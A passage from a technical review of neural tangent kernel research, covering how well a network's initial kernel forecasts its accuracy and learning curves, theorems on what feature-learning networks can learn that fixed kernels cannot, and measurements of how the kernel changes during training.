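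Centring removes only the part of the randomness that comes from the initial outputs. It raised the fully connected network's accuracy by more than 5 points. The flattened convolutional network lost 2.6 points under the weight scaling in the table but gained about 4 under standard scaling. A forecaster who knows the starting weights could put the initial outputs into the regression formula instead of centring. That may well make the forecast a less accurate classifier but bring it closer to the network's outputs, since the forecast has to include the network's random errors.

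#### Training choices that break the match

Weight decay, a common addition to the loss, pulls all weights towards zero. The regularization term in kernel regression instead penalizes distance from the starting weights, so the two favour different solutions even in a wide network. Weight decay helped every architecture that Lee and colleagues tried, but on its own it didn't make the fully connected or flattened networks outperform their kernels. Combining it with early stopping gave the flattened network another 10 to 15 points, enough to outperform its kernel.

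Lee and colleagues suggest a reason for that jump. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so shifting an object in the picture shifts the layer's activations by the same amount. This property has no effect on the outputs of a flattened network of infinite width, so the kernel can't benefit from it. They conjecture that a network can use it only far from the kernel regime.

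Learning rates above the limit for a fixed kernel added about 1 or 2 points to the fully connected and pooled networks, depending on the weight scaling, and about 5 points to the flattened network under standard scaling.

Other changes bring the accuracies closer together without making the forecast more credible. A tuned version of whitening, a preprocessing step that removes correlations between pixels, raised the pooled kernel's accuracy from 77% to 83%, within 1 or 2 points of the network's. The Gaussian-process kernel in the last column of the table describes an infinitely wide network under Bayesian inference, and researchers often interpret it as gradient descent on the last layer alone. The team didn't train the pooled network in either of these ways, yet this kernel comes a point closer to that network's accuracy than the tangent kernel does. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence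 that a kernel describes how a network learned.

Training the linearized network directly doesn't always give a usable forecast either. Lee and colleagues trained the linearized version of the pooled architecture for more than 10 million steps, but training accuracy never reached 90%. Test accuracy plateaued at about 70%, below that of both the network and the infinite-width kernel. Pooling widens the range of the kernel's eigenvalues by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels in the image, so some label patterns take about that many times longer to fit. The linearized network is equivalent to the regression formula at the end of training, which this model never reached.

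#### Small training sets

Kernels look best when training data is scarce. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared convolutional kernels with ResNet-34, a standard deep network, on random subsets of CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, a 14-layer kernel reached 36.57% accuracy and the network 33.15%. The kernel's lead fell to about 1 point with 640 images, and with 1,280 the network could come out ahead. These results show that the kernel is a good classifier for small data, but they don't test whether it forecasts ResNet-34's outputs, and ResNet-34 is not the finite-width version of the network behind that kernel.

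### Which tasks will be hard

*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) tested how well the initial kernel ranks tasks that use the same images but different labels.

Their measure of difficulty starts from the kernel's eigenfunctions φⱼ, which extend the label patterns on a training set to all possible inputs, and their eigenvalues λⱼ. For a target function f that assigns +1 or −1 to each input, let cⱼ be the average of φⱼ(x) f(x), which says how well f matches the j-th eigenfunction. The target alignment is

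α(f) = Σⱼ λⱼ cⱼ²

The theory of kernel regression bounds the error with a different quantity, the squared kernel norm Σⱼ cⱼ²/λⱼ. A small norm means kernel regression needs few examples. Estimating the norm requires the smallest eigenvalues, which are hard to compute accurately, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use alignment instead. They prove that the squared norm of such a target is at least 1/α(f). Low alignment therefore guarantees a large norm, but the norm can also be large when alignment is high.

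Suppose half of one target's squared length lies on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 and half on one with eigenvalue 0.0001. Its alignment is about 0.5 and its squared norm about 5,000. A second target lies entirely on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.25, so its alignment is 0.25 and its squared norm is 4. The first target is easier than the second by alignment but far harder by norm. The two measures can't conflict this way when each target is a single eigenfunction, because the alignment is then λⱼ and the squared norm 1/λⱼ.

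#### Images relabelled with eigenfunctions

The team first tested such targets. They computed the initial kernel on all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, took one eigenfunction at a time, and labelled each image by the sign of that eigenfunction rather than by what the image shows. They then trained a small fully connected network, the early convolutional network LeNet and the 18-layer ResNet18 on these tasks, along with the linearized version of each.

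Accuracy fell as the eigenvalue fell for both the linearized and the real networks. ResNet18 also needed more training steps to fit the harder tasks, and its weights moved further from their starting values. That both kinds of network ranked the tasks in the same order of difficulty is informative, because the mathematics doesn't guarantee this for a network whose kernel changes during training. However, the tasks favoured the kernel because the team built them from it.

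On these tasks the linearized networks were considerably more accurate than the real ones, the reverse of the usual result on image benchmarks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the real networks' lower accuracy mostly to changes in the kernel during training. Training with Adam gave the same result. On MNIST digits the order of task difficulty again held, but the accuracy curves of LeNet and its linearization crossed near the 500th eigenfunction, so which was better depended on the task.

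#### Labels along a direction in pixel space

The second test used tasks that a linear classifier could solve. Each input was random noise except along one direction u in pixel space, where its value was +1 or −1 depending on the label. The label is equally easy to recover whichever direction is chosen as u, but convolutional networks need far fewer examples to learn some directions than others.

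For inputs with a normal distribution, the team derived a formula for the alignment of such a task. The alignment equals the squared length of E[∇²f₀]u, where ∇²f₀ contains the mixed second derivatives of the initial output with respect to the weights and the input. The formula measures how much moving the input along u changes the gradient that training will follow, and it requires only the untrained network. The team used it to rank directions by alignment, and the convolutional networks were more accurate on the higher-ranked directions. The initial kernel forecast the order in both experiments, but the linearized networks were more accurate in the earlier one, and the real networks were much more accurate in this one.

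The ranking compares tasks for a given network. It shouldn't be used to compare networks on a given task, because another of their results shows that the network whose initial kernel best matches the labels can be the least accurate. They divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and measured how much of the label vector's length lay along the initial kernel's top 50 eigenvectors. The figure was 26.0% for the fully connected network, 25.8% for LeNet and 22.7% for ResNet18. Test accuracy rose in the same order, from 67.6% to 75.0% to 81.4%.

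When the real networks had an advantage on the same two-group task, it appeared mainly with larger training sets. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point to how far the weights move as the reason. A network can fit a few examples while its weights stay close to their starting values, where the first-order Taylor expansion is still accurate.

### Computing a learning curve from eigenvalues

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples n. For kernel regression, one can also use the kernel's eigenvalues to estimate this curve without running the regression. Sollich derived such an estimate in 2001 for a closely related method. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan applied the theory to infinitely wide networks in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020). Simon and colleagues then derived the estimate more simply in *The Eigenlearning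 Framework* (2021).

Their route begins with a quantity called learnability. If the target is the eigenfunction φᵢ and we draw n random training examples, the learnability Lᵢ is the fraction of φᵢ that the regression recovers on average. For regression without regularization, the learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions add up to n:

Σᵢ Lᵢ = n

This conservation law is exact for any finite training set. Each additional example adds one unit of learnability, and the eigenfunctions compete for it. An approximation then gives each one's share,

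Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where τ is a single threshold that makes the shares add up to n. The kernel has mostly learned the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues well above τ and has barely begun on those well below it. For a noise-free target with coefficient vᵢ on the i-th eigenfunction, the expected squared error on new inputs is approximately

[ n / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) ] × Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ²

The sum on the right is the part of the target that the regression has not learned. The factor in front is larger than 1 and accounts for overfitting. The regression must fit every training label exactly, so when it cannot learn the right eigenfunctions, it fits the labels with the wrong ones.

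Suppose a kernel has one eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, ten with eigenvalue 0.1 and a hundred with eigenvalue 0.01. With 15 examples, τ is 0.1, since 0.91 + 10 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.091 = 15. With 60 examples, τ is about 0.01. The table shows results for targets of length 1 that consist of a single eigenfunction.

| Eigenvalue of the target | Learnability, n = 15 | Squared error, n = 15 | Learnability, n = 60 | Squared error, n = 60 |
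|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.011 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.14 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Quadrupling the data cuts the error to about a twentieth on the middle target but only to about half on the hardest. At n = 15, the hardest target's error is above 1, which is worse than always predicting zero.

The scaling exponent follows from the same formula. Suppose the eigenvalues and the squared coefficients vᵢ² fall as powers of i, with vᵢ² proportional to i^(−b). With n examples, the kernel learns roughly the first n eigenfunctions. The remaining squared error is roughly the sum of the vᵢ² beyond n, which is proportional to n^(−(b−1)) if the eigenvalues fall fast enough. With b = 1.2, the squared error falls as n^(−0.2). A forecaster can estimate the eigenvalues and coefficients from the untrained network and a sample of labelled data, and extrapolate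 to larger training sets.

This theory describes kernel regression with given eigenvalues. It applies to a network only if the network's outputs match those of kernel regression with the same kernel, as they do in a wide lazy network. If training changes the kernel, the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions change too, and the learning curve calculated from the initial ones describes kernel regression with the initial kernel rather than the trained network. The problem gets worse when the kernel changes more on larger training sets, because each point on the network's learning curve then corresponds to a different kernel.

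### How fast real networks improve with data

On synthetic images of dogs and horses, Vyas and colleagues (2022) measured exponents of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the initial kernel. The differences show the size of the resulting error. They designed the experiment to give the kernels a fair chance. The network used the 1/√N scale factors, so it would converge to the infinite-width kernel if widened. They trained all three models with the same optimizer and settings, at a learning rate low enough for the kernels to converge. The network therefore passed the check comparing the learning rate with the largest eigenvalue, but the kernel forecast still failed.

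The exponents come from fitting the curve A(1/n + a)^β, where the constant a allows for a floor on the error. The network's measured error fell from 15.0% with 500 images to 4.1% with 64,000, an average slope of 0.27 on logarithmic axes. The fitted exponent of 0.307 is steeper because, in the fit, the floor accounts for some of the flattening. The exponents are best compared with one another, since the team fitted them all with this formula.

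The team then varied the network's width and training to see how much the result depended on them.

| Network | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| Base version, width 64 | 0.307 |
| Width 16 | 0.276 |
| Width 1,024 | 0.279 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| All examples in every step, no small batches | 0.294 |
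| No momentum | 0.310 |
| No early stopping | 0.292 |

The infinite-width kernel's exponent stayed between 0.213 and 0.219, below the network's in every row except one. On a second task, telling odd from even digits in photographs of house numbers, the exponents were 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.19 for the initial kernel. Subtracting the network's initial outputs made almost no difference to its error. A second-order Taylor expansion, which allows the kernel to change in a simple way, also failed to match the network's exponent.

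The exception is the row with the learning rate 1,000 times lower, where the exponent of 0.204 falls between those of the two kernels. The derivation of the kernel formula assumes infinitesimal steps, so the network's whole advantage might come from taking large ones. Vyas and colleagues leave this open because they lacked the resources to repeat the low-rate measurements at many widths. They did reach the small-step limit on an artificial task, in which the label is the product of two hidden signs among 30 noisy coordinates. The network still beat both kernels there, and larger steps improved it further. Large steps are therefore not necessary for an advantage on every task, but they may account for most of it on the dogs and horses.

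### When finite width hurts and when it helps

Vyas and colleagues also fixed the training set at 4,000 images and widened the network. The network's test error fell at first, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The initial kernel's error fell throughout, approaching the same value from above. On the house numbers, where they could go up to a width of 4,096 with 1,000 training images, the decline in the network's performance was more pronounced. Lee and colleagues had already seen accuracy peak at an intermediate width in the flattened convolutional network with the 1/√N scale factors. All their networks were large enough to fit the training set, so the drop in accuracy wasn't the familiar one that occurs when a model can only just fit its training data.

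Other work appears to contradict this. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) describes earlier findings that finite networks in the lazy regime generally perform worse than infinitely wide ones. The finite networks do worse because their initial kernel varies between seeds, with a variance inversely proportional to width. If this variation adds 0.04 to the squared error at width 500, it adds about 0.01 at width 2,000. Averaging the outputs of four networks of width 500 also reduces the added error to about 0.01.

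How much this matters depends on the size of the training set. With few examples, lack of data causes most of the error, and a wider network is hardly any better. As examples accumulate, the error of the infinite-width kernel keeps falling, and the random variation makes up more of the remaining error. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* cites analyses of two-layer networks in which variance from the initial weights contributes to the error once the width and the number of examples are comparable. This helps explain two results for fully connected networks with 2,048 units per layer. In the 2019 experiment, which used 256 training images, the network's outputs closely followed the kernel's. In the 2020 experiment, which used 45,000, a single network was 12 points less accurate than the kernel, and averaging many networks eliminated the difference.

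The two findings are compatible because finite width adds noise to the initial kernel, which raises the error, but also lets training change the kernel, which lowers the error on many image tasks. A lazy network's kernel doesn't change, so widening the network always helps by reducing the noise. In the networks that Vyas and colleagues trained, the benefit of changing the kernel outweighed the noise at moderate widths. Both effects shrink as the width grows, and the network's error approaches the infinite-width kernel's. The initial kernel has a lower exponent than the infinite-width kernel because it has the noise without the benefit of training. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior* also reports that feature-learning networks outperformed lazy ones.

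A forecaster can estimate the noise from initialization before training by drawing several sets of starting weights and comparing the forecasts of their initial kernels. This comparison doesn't measure the benefit from the kernel changing during training, so the forecasts can agree with each other and still be wrong.

Vyas and colleagues note that the equivalence between networks and kernels applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in nearly all practical networks the width is much smaller. For a training set of 50,000 images, the layers would have to be far wider than any in these experiments.

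### The cost of a forecast

Computing the kernel can take much longer than training the network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues needed up to 32 hours on four graphics processors to compute ResNet18's initial kernel on 60,000 images, but only about 40 minutes on one to train the network. The kernel thus took up to about 190 times as much processor time as training. This time grows with the square of the number of images, so the kernel for 6,000 images would take about 1.3 processor-hours, still about twice as long as training on the full task. Lee and colleagues put the infinite-width kernel of their pooled network at around 1,200 processor-hours for all of CIFAR-10, because the calculation compares every pixel position in one image with every position in the other.

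The computation required limited what the teams could test. Vyas and colleagues chose two-class tasks on low-resolution images partly to keep the kernel calculations feasible, and none of the comparisons includes a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In 2020 Lee and colleagues listed self-attention, the central component of transformers, among the parts still to study, along with normalization and residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer. Residual connections called for particular care because Goldblum and colleagues had earlier found in experiments that wide residual networks did not behave as the infinite-width limit predicts.

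## What can a network learn that its initial kernel cannot?

The initial kernel doesn't depend on the labels. If only one of 100 input coordinates determines the label, the kernel contains no information about which one, so kernel regression has to spread its training examples over all the functions the labels might have followed. A network whose kernel changes during training can use the labels to find the coordinate. In several theorems, this difference leads to a gap in the number of examples the two methods need.

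### Spreading examples over every direction

Without the initial output, the kernel regression formula is a weighted sum of n functions K(x, xᵢ), one per training input. The labels affect only the weights. Suppose the target is one of B candidate functions, all of the same size and uncorrelated. For each candidate, consider the fraction of its squared length that a weighted sum of the n functions can reproduce. These fractions add up to at most n, so kernel regression misses at least a fraction 1 − n/B of the target's squared length, averaged over the candidates. This limit applies to every kernel chosen before the labels are known and is closely related to the conservation law for learnability.

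Polynomials supply a great many candidates. The infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating both inputs together leaves K(x, x′) unchanged, because the random starting weights have no preferred direction. If the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, all polynomials of degree k that are uncorrelated with those of lower degree share one eigenvalue. In d dimensions, the number of independent ones is

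B(d, k) = [(2k + d − 2)/k] × C(k + d − 3, k − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For d = 100 and k = 3, this is (104/3) × 4,950 = 171,600. Since the kernel treats all of these polynomials alike, the limit holds for each of them and not only for their average.

| Training examples | Smallest possible share of a cubic target missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 94.2% |
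| 50,000 | 70.9% |
| 150,000 | 12.6% |

The actual error is higher, because the kernel also spends examples on polynomials of other degrees.

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a sharp version for large d. If n lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ), for a whole number ℓ and any small fixed δ > 0, kernel regression learns only the best approximation to the target by a polynomial of degree ℓ. Learning a polynomial of degree k therefore takes on the order of d^k examples. The paper's example is x₁³ − 3x₁, which depends on one coordinate. In 100 dimensions, d³ is a million. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) places the transition on the scale of d^k/k!, which is about 167,000 for k = 3 and close to the count above.

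The theorem requires inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere and a rotation-invariant kernel. It covers fully connected networks of any depth with independent Gaussian starting weights, so adding layers doesn't help in the lazy regime. It doesn't cover convolutional kernels, which are not rotation-invariant, or photographs, which are far from uniformly distributed on a sphere.

Ghorbani and colleagues found a similar limit on width. Even with unlimited data, the linearization of a network with one hidden layer can't learn a cubic target if the layer has far fewer than d² units, or 10,000 for inputs with d = 100 dimensions. In their 2019 simulations with 30 and 50 dimensions, the linearized network predicted the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates no better than a constant did. A network whose input weights they placed along the coordinate axes did much better. They chose those weights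 knowing the target, so the comparison shows that a network can represent the function, but not that gradient descent would learn it.

### A single neuron as the target

Training provably succeeds on a simpler target, σ(w · x), which is the output of one hidden unit with unknown weights w. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* shows that when σ is bounded, smooth and always increasing, gradient descent on a single-unit network recovers the target from about d log d examples, up to a constant factor (d log d is about 460 for d = 100). A rotation-invariant kernel still has a positive error when the number of examples is any fixed power of d, because it learns only a polynomial approximation of the target and σ isn't a polynomial.

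That error can be small, however. For σ = erf, a smooth S-shaped function, and large d, the kernel misses 8.6% of the target's squared length when n is well above d but well below d³. It misses 1.9% between d³ and d⁵, and about 0.5% between d⁵ and d⁷. The error is larger for a steeper unit. For erf(5z), where z = w · x, the first two figures are 28.6% and 17.1%. The theorem that a kernel cannot learn a neuron therefore does not rule out a kernel forecast that gets most of the outputs nearly right.

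It seems paradoxical that a network with one unit learns the target while a very wide network that behaves like its kernel does not. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* attributes this to the 1/√N scale factor. The theorem about kernels no longer applies under mean-field scaling.

### One large gradient step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, studied how much one step of gradient descent can change a network with one hidden layer. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target depends on one direction β. The number of examples n, the input dimension d and the number of hidden units N grow in proportion. With that little data, neither the network's initial kernel nor any smooth rotation-invariant kernel can beat the best linear function of the input. The researchers took one gradient step on the input weights, then fitted the output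 weights by regularized regression on fresh examples.

The step helps because it moves every hidden unit along nearly the same line, given by the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ of the training inputs weighted by their labels. If the labels tend to rise along β, the inputs' components along β add up in this sum while their other components largely cancel. For the target erf(β · x) without label noise, the component along β accounts for about 48% of the sum's squared length when n = d, and about 90% when n = 10d.

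How much the units change depends on the learning rate. If it stays constant as the width N grows, each unit's weights change only slightly. Regression on the updated units is then more accurate than on the initial ones, but still no more accurate than the best linear function. If the learning rate grows as √N, each unit's response changes by about as much as its initial size, as it does under μP. When the target and the network both use erf, the error then falls in proportion to d/n once n/d is large enough, while the kernels' error stays above 8.6% however large n/d is.

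The function erf suits this method unusually well. After the step, a unit's input is κz plus noise from its starting weights, where z = β · x and κ depends on how far the unit moved. If the noise has variance 1, erf(κz + noise) averages to erf(κz/√3), so units with κ = √3 reproduce the target exactly on average.

When both functions are tanh, the error also falls below the kernels' limit, but Ba and colleagues don't prove that it goes to zero. Their general bound includes ten times the error of the best such average, so for many pairs of functions it is too loose to show any advantage over the kernels. They expect that learning good features usually takes more than one step. Their proof also assumes fresh data, so it doesn't cover fitting both layers to the same examples. Even so, a single step can change the features enough to make a forecast from the initial kernel wrong.

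### What the first step misses

This result does not cover the cubic target x₁³ − 3x₁. For Gaussian inputs, the average of x₁(x₁³ − 3x₁) is 3 − 3 = 0, so the label-weighted sum has no systematic component along the first coordinate. The sum therefore can't be used to identify the first coordinate as the only one the target depends on.

*The merged-staircase property* (2022) studies when a two-layer network with mean-field scaling can learn a target that depends on a few unknown coordinates of its input. Each input is a list of d signs, each +1 or −1. The network trains on each example only once, and the number of examples is proportional to d. The target is a weighted sum of products of coordinates. It has the merged-staircase property if those products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one coordinate that the earlier ones don't contain. The property is necessary for learning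 in this setting, and nearly sufficient.

The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the property. The average of y · x₁ is 1, so the first steps build up the weights on x₁. Once hidden units respond to x₁, the average of y · x₁x₂, which is also 1, produces a gradient on the weights for x₂. The weights on x₃ then grow in the same way. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the average of y times any single coordinate or pair of coordinates is zero, so the first steps don't build up the weights on any of the three coordinates.

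The easier terms do not help a fixed kernel learn the cubic term. There are 161,700 products of three coordinates out of 100, and the limit of 1 − n/B applies to the last term of the staircase as well as to x₁x₂x₃ alone. The cubic parts of the two targets are about equally hard for the kernel, but the targets differ greatly in difficulty for the network, so ranking tasks by the initial kernel can miss such differences.

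Bai and Lee (2020, *Beyond Linearization*) reduced the number of examples needed by a different method. They keep the Taylor expansion around the starting weights but make the second-order term dominate. To do this, they multiply each hidden unit's weight change by a random sign. In a network of 10,000 units, they let each unit's weights move by about 0.1, compared with 0.01 in the lazy regime. The random signs make the first-order terms largely cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. The second-order terms contain the square of the sign, which is always 1, so they don't cancel and add up to about 1.

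For polynomials on roughly uniform inputs, their bound on the number of examples needed is lower than the corresponding kernel bound by a factor of order d. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the kernel needs more data. The training method is also unusual because it uses random signs.

### Carrying features to a second task

The fixed kernel also limits what a network can carry from one task to another. Suppose a lazy network has finished training on an old task and its output is now g(x). It then trains all its weights on a new task with inputs X and labels y. Since the kernel hasn't changed, the result is

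f(x) = g(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − g(X))

If the kernel stays fixed during pretraining, training on a new task differs from training from scratch only in the network's starting outputs. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs keeps its old outputs, but its kernel is no better suited than before to tasks involving ears or fur.

Reversing the labels of the new task shows how limited this kind of transfer is. Suppose the untrained network outputs zero, and training from scratch would leave its output on some new input 0.4 below the correct value. If training on the old task first raises the final output by 0.3, the error shrinks to 0.1. With reversed labels, training from scratch would leave the output 0.4 above the correct value. The old task still raises it by 0.3, because that shift doesn't depend on y, so the error grows to 0.7. The average squared error over the two versions is 0.25,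 compared with 0.16 from scratch. The difference is always the square of the shift, so earlier training of a lazy network never helps on average over a task and its reversal. Features such as ears would be equally useful for both versions.

Training a lazy network changes its hidden units collectively, as St-Arnaud and colleagues describe, but that change doesn't help it learn a second task. When all the weights train on the second task, the earlier training affects the output only through the kernel and the starting output, and the kernel is the same as before. Yang and Hu showed that fitting only a new output layer doesn't help either. Nor does longer training, because the theorems cover more than the first step.

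A lazy network can still transfer something through its starting output. A network with more weights than examples can fit the new task in many ways, and the starting point affects which solution it reaches and how quickly. If the new task is the old one with a fresh sample of data, starting from g can help a good deal. It doesn't help with tasks that share features but relate them to the labels differently.

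A third objection takes the accuracy of kernels on ordinary tasks as evidence that they explain why networks do well on a single task. If they do, and kernels can't transfer features, then good accuracy and successful transfer must have unrelated causes, which seems implausible. The first premise is weak, because kernels were far less accurate than convolutional networks and gained far less from extra data.

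The argument therefore holds for lazy networks, and it also gives a way to detect networks that aren't lazy. If a network starts with zero output and earlier training lowers its average squared error over a new task and that task's reversal, the network didn't stay in the lazy regime. A kernel taken from the network after the old task can succeed without contradicting the argument, because that kernel already depends on the old labels.

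### Where a fixed kernel does as well or better

The theorems predict an enormous gap for targets that depend on a few directions, yet kernels come within several points of networks on some image tasks. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this by the distribution of the inputs. In their model the target depends only on d₀ of the d directions. The inputs have variance r² along each of those directions and variance 1 along the others. The kernel then behaves as if the number of dimensions were

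d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

and learning a polynomial of degree k takes on the order of d_eff^k examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

Their simulations use d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. At those values, a kernel needs on the order of a billion examples to learn a cubic target when r² = 1, because the inputs carry no information about which directions matter. When r² = 8, the effective dimension is 128 and the kernel needs about 2 million examples. When r² = 64, it needs about 4,000, as many as if it used only the 16 relevant directions. The kernel still does not depend on the labels, but it needs fewer examples because the inputs already emphasize the right directions.

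Images have a similar structure, since most of their variance and class information lies in coarse patterns. To test whether this helps kernels, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a two-layer network and several kernel models on Fashion-MNIST. Their accuracies were similar on the original images, but when noise was added to the fine detail of both training and test images, the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the network. Ghorbani and colleagues also replaced the coarse patterns in CIFAR-10 images with random noise of the same covariance, and a convolutional network again lost less accuracy than its kernel. In their simulations, however, the network also got worse as the inputs became less concentrated, which their theory doesn't explain.

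Some targets have no special directions for a network to find. One example is a cubic polynomial in 100 dimensions whose 171,600 coefficients are independent Gaussian draws. Each noiseless label gives one linear equation in those coefficients, so 50,000 labels leave at least 70.9% of the target undetermined on average. For this target, the limits in the earlier table apply to every learning method, including networks that learn features.

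More generally, suppose the target is a random draw from a Gaussian process with covariance kernel K. If the regularization term equals the variance of any label noise, regression with K has the lowest expected squared error of any method. A network whose kernel moves away from K can't do better on average, and it will do worse if the movement changes its predictions. The tasks on which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw linearized networks beat real ones also favoured the kernel by construction.

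Even when a target has a special direction, a small training set may not reveal it. In the setting of Ba and colleagues, with the target erf(β · x) and only one example for every ten dimensions (n/d = 0.1), β accounts for about 8% of the squared length of the label-weighted sum, so a large step moves the hidden units mostly along noise. Their guarantee for large steps requires n/d to exceed a constant, so below that constant a large step might make the features worse than the random ones it started from. Small steps are safer. Ba and colleagues proved that, in the limit they studied, small steps never hurt at any n/d, although the benefit vanishes as the network's width becomes much larger than the number of training examples.

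## How does the kernel change while a network trains?

Most evidence about how the tangent kernel changes comes from computing it from the network's current weights at intervals during training and comparing the results. In image networks, the kernel changes fastest at the start of training and becomes more aligned with the labels. In some tasks, the important change comes long after the network has fitted its training data, so a forecast from the initial kernel can look right for most of training and still be wrong at the end.

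### Measuring the change

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, compare kernels by computing the table of kernel values on a fixed set of inputs at two moments, K and K′. Their kernel distance is

S = 1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

Here ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The distance is zero when one table is a multiple of the other. This suits forecasting because doubling every kernel value leaves k(x)ᵀK⁻¹ unchanged, so training reaches the same outputs in half the time. Kernel velocity is the distance between kernels 0.4 epochs apart, divided by that interval (an epoch is one pass through the training set).

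Neither quantity involves the labels. Target alignment does:

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

The alignment between the kernel K and the labels y, normalized by ‖K‖, reaches 1 only if K is a multiple of yyᵀ, the matrix whose entry for two inputs is the product of their labels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ranked tasks by an alignment that does not divide by ‖K‖. Dividing by ‖K‖ is essential during training because the kernel can grow a hundredfold.

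The same change in a kernel can be small when measured by kernel distance and large when measured by alignment. Suppose 100 inputs have labels of +1 or −1 and the kernel is the identity, so that a training step on one input does not change the outputs on the others. The alignment is then 1/√100 = 0.1. If training raises the eigenvalue along the label pattern from 1 to 6 and leaves the others unchanged, the alignment rises to 0.52, but the distance between the old and new kernels is only 0.10.

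Another measure is the test error of a model fitted with the kernel extracted at time t. It takes far more computation than the others, but it is the only one that depends on predictions for new inputs.

### The first few epochs

Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel of ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, as it trained on CIFAR-10 and on the 100-class CIFAR-100. The kernel's velocity dropped steeply over the first two or three epochs, then leveled off above zero. Standard training schedules cut the learning rate partway through, which could itself slow the kernel, so the team repeated the run at a constant rate. They saw the same pattern, and other convolutional networks behaved similarly.

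At various epochs, the team copied the network, trained two copies on differently ordered random batches, and measured the error along the straight line between the copies' final weights. For copies made very early, the error rose in the middle of the line, so they had ended in separate low-error regions. For copies made after two or three epochs, when the fast phase ended, this barrier was gone and the copies agreed more often on test images. Batch order therefore has a large effect on the final network while the kernel is changing fastest, and a forecast from the starting weights does not account for it.

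To test how useful the changing kernel was, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its first-order Taylor expansion at the current weights, and trained only the expansion after that. Switching after three or four epochs cut the test error to a third or less of the initial kernel's, and switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave roughly the same error as training the network normally for all 200 epochs.

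These results somewhat overstate how well the linearized model performs. Fort and colleagues chose its stopping time using the test error. The expansion also starts from the network's outputs at the switch, so a model linearized late keeps most of what the network has already learned. In a wider residual network, the linearized model's error improved too, but putting its final weights back into the real network did not improve accuracy. The weights had evidently moved out of the region where the expansion describes the network, and a low error for the linearized model doesn't show that the network would have followed the same training path.

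Large training steps explain only part of the gap in the early epochs. The team also continued training the real network from the same switching points at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the original. When the switch came within the first few epochs, the real network still ended with a lower error than the linearized model. This advantage disappeared at about the same time as the barrier. After that point, a kernel learned from the data describes slow training well.

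### Does the kernel settle down?

Vyas and colleagues interpret the same kind of evidence differently. They extracted the kernel of their dogs-and-horses network at many points in training, refitted it each time to all 64,000 training images without using the network's outputs, and plotted test error against time on logarithmic axes. For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the extracted kernel barely improved, and the initial kernel's error followed the network's closely. The extracted kernel's error then fell along a straight line, and it was still falling at the same slope when the plot ended after 32 epochs. By then, the network's training error had dropped below 5%.

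A straight line on log-log axes means that the error is proportional to a power of time. Suppose the error is 20% after one epoch and falls as t^(−0.3). It drops by 3.8 percentage points in the next epoch, but by only 1.6 points between epochs 16 and 32. Each doubling of the training time removes the same 19% of the remaining error, so the behaviour never changes, even though the curve seems to have a fast phase and a slow one on ordinary axes.

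Vyas and colleagues say that their results are compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, so the two groups disagree about whether some early epoch marks a transition, not about how fast the error falls. The straight line is good evidence against a transition in the kernel's usefulness, at least on this task. But Fort and colleagues also found that the kernel's velocity falls and then levels off, and that a barrier vanishes. Neither finding is an artefact of the axes, and Vyas and colleagues measured neither quantity. The kernel may well switch from fast to slow movement while its test error improves at a constant proportional rate, because a small movement in the right direction can reduce the error more than a large one in a useless direction. The experiments also differed in their number of classes, weight scaling and learning rate, any of which could matter.

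Vyas and colleagues' result is more discouraging for forecasting. They found that the kernels from epochs 10 and 32, like the initial kernel, improved more slowly than the network as the number of training images grew. A kernel taken after a short period of training will forecast a lower error than the initial kernel does, but it will still underestimate the benefit of extra data.

### Why the kernel turns towards the labels

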